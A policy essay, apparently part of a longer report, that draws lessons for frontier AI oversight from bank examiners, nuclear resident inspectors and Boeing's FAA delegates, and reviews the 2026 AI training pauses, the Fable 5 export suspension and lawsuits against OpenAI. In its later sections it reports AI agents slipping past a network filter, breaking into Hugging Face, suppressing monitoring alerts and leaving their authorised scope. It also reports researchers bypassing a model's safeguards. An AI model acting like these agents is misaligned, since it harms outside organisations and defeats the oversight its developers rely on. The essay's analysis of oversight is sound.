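Most cases stop at the first step. New York Fed figures for the largest firms in its district, rounded to the nearest ten, show 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones between January 2011 and November 2014, but only 20 memoranda or similar measures and 20 formal actions. The counts alone don't show whether this is because firms usually fixed what examiners told them to fix or because the Federal Reserve was slow to punish them.

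### Whether closer supervision lowers risk

The effect of bank examiners is hard to measure because they spend more time on banks that worry them. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would therefore make supervision seem to cause trouble.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) measures the effect of supervision by comparing banks that get different amounts of it for reasons that have little to do with their risk. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and records of examiners' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. If two similar banks each have $20 billion in assets, but one is the largest in its district and the other is the tenth largest in its own, the first will probably get more of its examiners'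 time.

The study matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower. The top-ranked banks, which got more attention from supervisors, had less risky loans, more stable results and less sensitivity to downturns in their industry. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Their shareholders may still have earned less in exchange for the extra safety, because an earlier summary by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that lower risk in the banks' shares came with correspondingly lower returns.

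This is the best evidence in any of the three industries that closer supervision works. New York Fed staff wrote the study, but its method is sensible, and a New York Fed survey of research describes a separate study that found banks became less risky after public enforcement actions. However, the main study compares more supervision with less, so it doesn't measure the effect of having examiners versus having none. It also needs many similar banks and years of data on their loans, so nobody could repeat it with a handful of AI developers.

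### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, before those withdrawals went through.

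The Federal Reserve (2023) published a critical review of its own role seven weeks later. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve review shows how slowly examiners acted on what they knew:

- **2020 to 2022:** Three yearly examinations identified shortcomings in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. Examiners issued no formal finding on this until November 2022.
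- **Autumn 2021:** Examiners told the bank that it was managing its cash needs poorly. They considered rating its governance as deficient, but officials decided that they didn't have enough evidence, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier.
- **August 2022:** They finally issued the lower rating, which normally leads to a memorandum of understanding.
- **March 2023:** The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed.

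The examiners described much of the danger in advance. On 1 December 2022, they warned senior officials that a shortage of cash was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bank faced large losses if it had to sell securities to cover further withdrawals. But the examiners discussed a possible recession, not a run on the bank within months, and the reviewers concluded that supervisors never fully understood how vulnerable the bank was.

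The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the supervision as "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they dropped a planned memorandum on the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. The hours they spent on the bank also fell between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing.

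The reviewers partly blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks that followed a 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts that supervision failed but attributes more of the collapse to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate policy. On either account, the examiners had enough information to demand that the bank fix its problems faster.

Secrecy made this worse, because depositors couldn't see the findings or ratings and so couldn't press the bank to act on them. Banking has a good reason for secrecy, because news of a bad rating might start a run. AI developers don't face that risk, so the risk of a run would be a poor reason to keep an evaluator's findings from the public.

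### Examiners who grow close to the bank

Examiners who spend years with the same managers may start to see the bank as those managers do. The Federal Reserve therefore moves the head of each team at least every five years, with occasional exceptions, and applies the same limit to the other members. Eisenbach and colleagues found that heads of New York teams stayed about 2.3 years on average.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how changing examiners can weaken oversight. When the bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, it moved to a new team of large-bank examiners, who needed months to make their first assessments and inherited the old team's favourable rating. New examiners may also be reluctant to contradict colleagues who knew the company better.

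Staff described pressure from inside the Federal Reserve, and rotating examiners would not have relieved it. The reviewers did not mainly blame friendships between examiners and bankers. The officials who checked the examiners' work did not correct the problem. In 2022 they rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the "superior ability" of the team at Silicon Valley Bank.

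The Federal Reserve has since made supervision lighter. Fortune (2025) reported that examiners would concentrate on material financial risks, that banks could certify some matters themselves, and that the Fed was cutting its supervisory staff by about 30%. In a February 2026 speech, its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that examiners should ask which events could make a bank's strategy fail instead of whether the bank had documented everything. Asking that question more often might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. But Columbia SIPA (2026) slides on the changes summarise research concluding that supervision works best when it acts early and that delay makes failures more severe. The changes also raise the threshold for issuing findings, which makes early action harder.

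More large banks now count as well managed, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Since the Federal Reserve changed how it awards the ratings, the increase is weak evidence that the banks have improved.

### Inspectors at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two of its inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant. Its predecessor began testing this arrangement in June 1974, and the NRC adopted it in 1977, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Twenty inspectors were at work in 1978. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979, the NRC quickly expanded the programme and had inspectors at every operating site by 1981.

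Resident inspectors at nuclear plants visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed known problems. Some of their visits are at night or on weekends. Section 50.70 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires a plant to give them immediate access equivalent to that of its regular employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. AI companies have voluntarily promised evaluators much the same access.

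Employees can also take safety concerns straight to the inspectors. This gives a worker who wants to report a manager a much safer route than an OpenAI engineer would have by approaching Apollo's evaluators uninvited, because the evaluators would have to involve the company.

The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one plant and discourages them from attending social events with its staff. They must disclose any existing relationships with plant employees or contractors. Keeping this distance is harder because inspectors usually live in the communities around the plants. Their assessments appear publicly every quarter, as the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* explains, so readers can see the findings without relying on the plant's account.

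If the inspectors find a serious problem, they tell the operator and their own managers at the NRC. The NRC can take enforcement action, and it issues the licences that plants need to operate. Plant managers know this, so an inspector doesn't need to win an argument with them.

American plants have a good safety record, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to resident inspectors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists many other changes after 1979, including better operator training and emergency planning. Every operating plant has had inspectors for more than 40 years, so researchers can't compare these plants with American plants that had none. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. This is believable, but the employee was defending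 the programme.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce its routine inspections. This and other recent and proposed changes would cut inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Plants would keep their two inspectors, but Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says they would also help with engineering inspections and fill gaps elsewhere. This may leave them less time for their daily rounds.

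The NRC argues that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that some inspections find very little. But an inspection can find little because staff prepare for it, and they might stop preparing when the inspectors stop coming. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, pointed Nilsen to Japan's Fukushima disaster, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's owner and of "self-inspections" that missed safety problems.

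The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also losing experienced people. One of its commissioners told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Even inspectors with unrestricted access need specialists to consult when a reading looks odd.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

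The FAA, the American aviation regulator, handles the shortage of expertise differently. Under a programme that Congress required, it lets manufacturers do some of the certification of their own aircraft. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check systems and designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have to hire a second set of engineers. But they have a conflict of interest, because delaying an aircraft also delays their employer's product.

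Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Before both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report, but much of it concerns specific events that others could check.

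Some authorised representatives failed to tell the FAA important facts, according to AirInsight. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. The FAA had chosen to rely on these representatives to watch Boeing on its behalf, so it had little chance of hearing about the problem from anyone else.

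Boeing also withheld test information about an in-flight condition. Official guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. The investigators called the withholding "inexcusable" but accepted that no rule had required Boeing to share the information with the FAA or the airlines. They wanted disclosure of such results to be mandatory. A frontier developer could likewise say it broke no rule by withholding test results if its contract lets it choose which ones an evaluator sees.

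Commercial pressure affected the whole 737 MAX programme. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep costs down and production on schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In a separate inquiry, an engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass the same tests, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". The committee noted that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on people who did the agency's work inside Boeing.

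Some FAA engineers objected to Boeing's choices. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Moving every authorised representative onto the government payroll would not have solved that problem.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Nuclear inspectors have the strongest position of the three because the plant can't choose them, pay them or send them away, and their employer can punish the plant. Evaluators at AI companies have no such backing. METR's access at Anthropic is roughly what a nuclear inspector gets, but it depends on a contract. The developers' own safety teams are much like Boeing's authorised representatives, who may be honest and expert but still depend on the company for their careers. A law could give outside evaluators a right of entry,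 and the EU's AI Act already provides something close to that for individual investigations.

Regulators also have to use their legal powers quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners took more than nine months to lower its rating after making findings about its cash needs. An AI developer could launch two new models in that time. An AI inspector's serious findings would need short deadlines, with an automatic consequence if the developer missed them. Otherwise, officials could spend months deciding whether they had enough evidence about a model that the company had already replaced.

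Inspectors need superiors who will support them. Staff at the Federal Reserve and the FAA saw signs of trouble that their organisations didn't act on strongly enough. An AI agency could require managers who overrule an inspector to record their reasons and send them to someone outside the chain of command. A determined manager could still overrule an inspector to please a company, but that would be harder to hide.

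The lack of accepted safety standards is a bigger problem for AI. A law could let officials act on a broad judgement that a practice is unsafe, as bank examiners can. But such judgements are easy to dispute, which is partly why Silicon Valley Bank's examiners kept collecting evidence.

Standards alone aren't enough, though. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the problem with the 737 MAX was that "it was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reports. Silicon Valley Bank had its own measures of risk and changed the assumptions behind them when the results looked bad. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework could do something similar.

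Much of a nuclear inspector's daily work doesn't depend on a theory of how dangerous a reactor is, and this part would transfer well to AI. An evaluator could check that monitors are running, that agents have only the permissions the company says they have, and that staff respond to alerts as company policy requires. They could read the logs and return a week later to see whether the company has fixed a fault. These checks might well have exposed the gaps in monitoring that OpenAI disclosed only in August 2026, though they wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

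AI also has no long operating record. The NRC can debate which inspections to cut because it has 25 years of results from its current system, but a frontier developer's record largely starts again with each new model. Even in older industries, records can mislead when a company changes fast, as Silicon Valley Bank's satisfactory ratings did. AI inspectors should therefore be slower than the NRC to reward good behaviour with fewer visits, particularly after a large jump in a model's abilities.

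Comparing companies would be easier to arrange. The Federal Reserve examines several large banks on the same subject at once, which helps it spot unusual firms and problems that affect the whole industry. Specialists from different teams also meet most weeks to compare notes. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings, for example, look much more alarming when compared with its peers' totals.

Many of the procedures around frontier models are similar enough to compare across developers, even though the models differ more than bank loans do. Evaluators could ask each developer how many of its agents can change its own code, and how long staff take to respond to a serious alert. Developers would worry about leaks to rivals, but banks have secrets too, and the Federal Reserve can compare banks because all of its examiners report to the same public authority. An AI regulator could likewise collect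 confidential findings from every developer, even if private evaluators did most of the work.

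## Who can stop a training run or a release

A finding protects people only if someone acts on it. In the publicly known cases from 2026 in which a frontier developer paused training, the company itself made the decision. In June, the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it did not restrict training.

### The halts of 2026

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
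|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department, under export-control law | 18 days from 12 June |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer |
| Work in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools | OpenAI | Open-ended, from late September |
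| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Shelved in September, shortly before the planned October release |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning that prepared models for release. The September pause was broader. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions. It stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

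Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments and halted external hacking evaluations.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. A regulator with nobody inside OpenAI would have struggled to act as quickly. But OpenAI also decided what would be enough to restart the runs, and an outsider who disagreed could not have kept them stopped.

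A short pause in training is fairly easy to undo. The developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, so it mainly loses computing time and has to delay the release. But a pause doesn't remove the danger, because the developer still has the checkpoint and staff could keep using it for other work unless the company forbids that too.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against hackers.

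Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, although the letter had not ordered a full shutdown. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

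Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions cited in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain how the models could be used for military intelligence. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without first consulting the public.

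Lawyers disagree about whether this law covers what Anthropic's customers do. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 get answers without seeing its weights or code, and the government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could still argue that the rules apply because a foreign company might ask the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, since the rules also exempt software whose source code a skilled person could recover with a lot of work.

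In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

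The facts were disputed as well as the law. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including some much less capable ones, could write the same code. Anthropic ran that test itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

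Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, and said the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its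 promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

The episode proves that a government can take a leading model away from the public within hours, even without a law on AI safety. It is a poor example for a regulator to follow, because Anthropic learned the reasons mostly by word of mouth and had no set way to dispute them. Some supporters of oversight objected too. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay in Transformer by a writer who had backed "every serious attempt" to make AI oversight reviewable, described export control as the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

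The order also gave other developers reason to wonder how voluntary the government's requests are. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary early testing and disclaimed any mandatory licence. Yet OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

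Export controls would still be an awkward way to stop a training run. American staff could continue the run on American computers without exporting anything, and an export-control order might bar foreign researchers from working on it who could help make the model safer.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The state claims that OpenAI broke consumer law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

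California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents in the complaint, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation.

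A court order could matter far more than the penalty, because a judge could forbid OpenAI to run hacking agents unless it had properly isolated them. But California must first persuade a court. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company could also point to its many changes and argue that it has already fixed the worst faults.

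The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is at an earlier stage. It opened an investigation in the summer and sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. Evaluators working under contract have no power to issue such demands or take sworn testimony.

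The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. Some of its past computer security cases have produced billions of dollars in settlements, while others have ended with no action, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*. The FTC's focus on consumers also limits it. It could readily challenge a company that falsely advertised sealed test environments, but would find it harder to challenge one that had promised nothing.

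Neither case is likely to stop a particular training run in time. But days before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit asking a court to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). They argue that the companies can't adequately control what they build.

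### A finding in the third week of training

Suppose a developer plans a ten-week training run in which agents may change code only inside a test project. After three weeks, an evaluator reads 500 transcripts and finds 20 in which agents used stolen passwords to get into other projects. The managers blame a faulty task and want to keep training while they repair it. If the run includes 100,000 attempts a week and the evaluator's sample is typical, agents will do this about 28,000 more times before the run ends.

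Under some arrangements, no outsider is present during training. In those cases, the evaluator is one of the company's own staff.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it, and when | Who may publish it | Who may halt the run | If the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Safety staff and managers, the same day | The company | Management, or safety staff if management lets them | Management decides; staff can go to the board or a whistleblower channel |
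| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator and the company, the same day, if the evaluator has access to this run | The evaluator, after redactions; under some contracts, only with the company's approval | The company | The run continues; the evaluator can publish its objection or, under some contracts, go to a board committee |
| Standards body, on Hassabis's plan | Company staff at once; the body only after training, if the company tells it or its tests reveal the habit | The company; the plan doesn't say what the body may publish | The company; the body could block the release once its tests are compulsory | The run continues; the two sides argue later about whether the model passes |
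| Auditor required by law, as in Illinois from 2028 | Company staff at once; the auditor at the next yearly audit | The company, which must publish a redacted copy of the audit | The company | The run continues; the state can sue if the company broke its own safety framework |
| Government regulator | Company staff at once; the regulator when the company reports it or an inspector finds it | The regulator, within its confidentiality rules, or the company | The regulator, if the law covers training; otherwise the company | If the regulator has that power, the company must stop and can then appeal |

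The company's own staff can act fastest. OpenAI's half-hour rule for pausing work would help if the monitoring system raised an alarm. But an evaluator who notices a pattern across three weeks of transcripts may have to persuade a manager that it is serious. Managers could also fix the task, continue the run and never disclose the problem publicly.

An embedded evaluator gives the public a better chance of hearing about the problem. METR could publish such a finding about Anthropic without the company's approval. At OpenAI, METR has access to one agreed run, so it might never see the transcripts if the problem arose in a different run. Delay is a difficulty at both companies. An evaluator that took two weeks to write up the finding and four more weeks to settle redactions would publish at the end of the ninth week, with one week of training left.

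The standards body and the auditor would both get involved only after the harm. The auditor might not record a violation if the framework doesn't cover agents leaving their permitted scope. Illinois's 72-hour reporting rule could involve the state much sooner than the auditor, but 20 break-ins to other projects at the same company might not meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

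Most of the proposed designs would not let a regulator overrule the managers in this case. Amodei's plan covers only releases, and the European Union's powers over training are disputed. Stolen passwords inside one company would probably not amount to the "imminent catastrophic risk" that the FRONTIER Act requires.

A law could get around this by setting a lower threshold for a short pause than for a long one. An inspector who found repeated breaches might be able to stop a run for three days while the agency examined the evidence, but the agency would need much stronger evidence to extend the pause. A mistaken three-day pause would do far less damage than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users.

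### Whether inspection gives false assurance

Those who want a halt or a binding limit can accept that evaluators find real problems. They object that evaluators who can't stop a training run or a release may still make dangerous work look respectable. In their view, lawmakers and customers worry less when a company tells them that independent experts are watching.

There is some evidence that companies cite outside evaluators in their own defence when a public authority tries to act against them. When California sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken since the attack. When the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours. Both statements may be accurate.

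The evaluator's position makes this worse. If it thinks a run is too dangerous, it can leave in protest, but then it loses its access and the public loses its reports. So it always has a defensible reason to stay, even if the company ignores most of what it says. OpenAI, for example, kept running large groups of agents after METR's Frontier Risk Report warned of rogue deployments, and the Hugging Face attack followed two months later.

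A binding limit settles in advance when work must stop, so staff don't have to argue about it once the work is under way. The rule might be that no agent may practise hacking until an outside team has tried and failed to escape from the test environment, or that nobody may train a model above a certain size. Staff then only have to check whether the company has met the condition. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed ban on superintelligent AI is the extreme version of such a limit. Documenting mistakes well does not address the concern of people who believe that a single mistake could be irreversible.

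Reports have effects even when their authors can't give orders. California's complaint, for example, draws on OpenAI's disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and on a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Its count of the agents that joined the attack also matches the count METR's team published in August. Prosecutors would have had much less information if OpenAI and the investigators had kept these findings private. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

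Reports can also put pressure on boards. Directors who have read an evaluator's warning can't later claim they weren't warned, and they can replace an executive who ignored it. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to a board committee. This could plausibly influence a company, but there is no public case yet of a board stopping a run because of an outside evaluator's report.

The suspension of Fable 5 is another argument for inspection. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the model could do anything that older models couldn't, and they had no evidence that both trusted. An evaluator they both trusted could have tested this in a few days, perhaps before anyone sent a letter. A power to halt would be less open to abuse, and easier to defend in court, if it depended on such findings.

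The critics are right about a training run that is already under way, because publicity and lawsuits take months. California took four months just to file a complaint. But the critics haven't shown that companies would have been more cautious without evaluators, or that lawmakers would have passed a limit without evaluators inside the companies to reassure them. Congress did not enact the licensing plans of 2023, when there were no embedded evaluators.

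Evaluators can help reduce false assurance themselves. In each report, they could state what the company did about every serious finding, on what date, and whether the run continued in the meantime. They could also ask for a contract clause that pauses a run for a few days if they find a kind of behaviour that both sides have defined in advance, and that requires the board committee to approve the restart.
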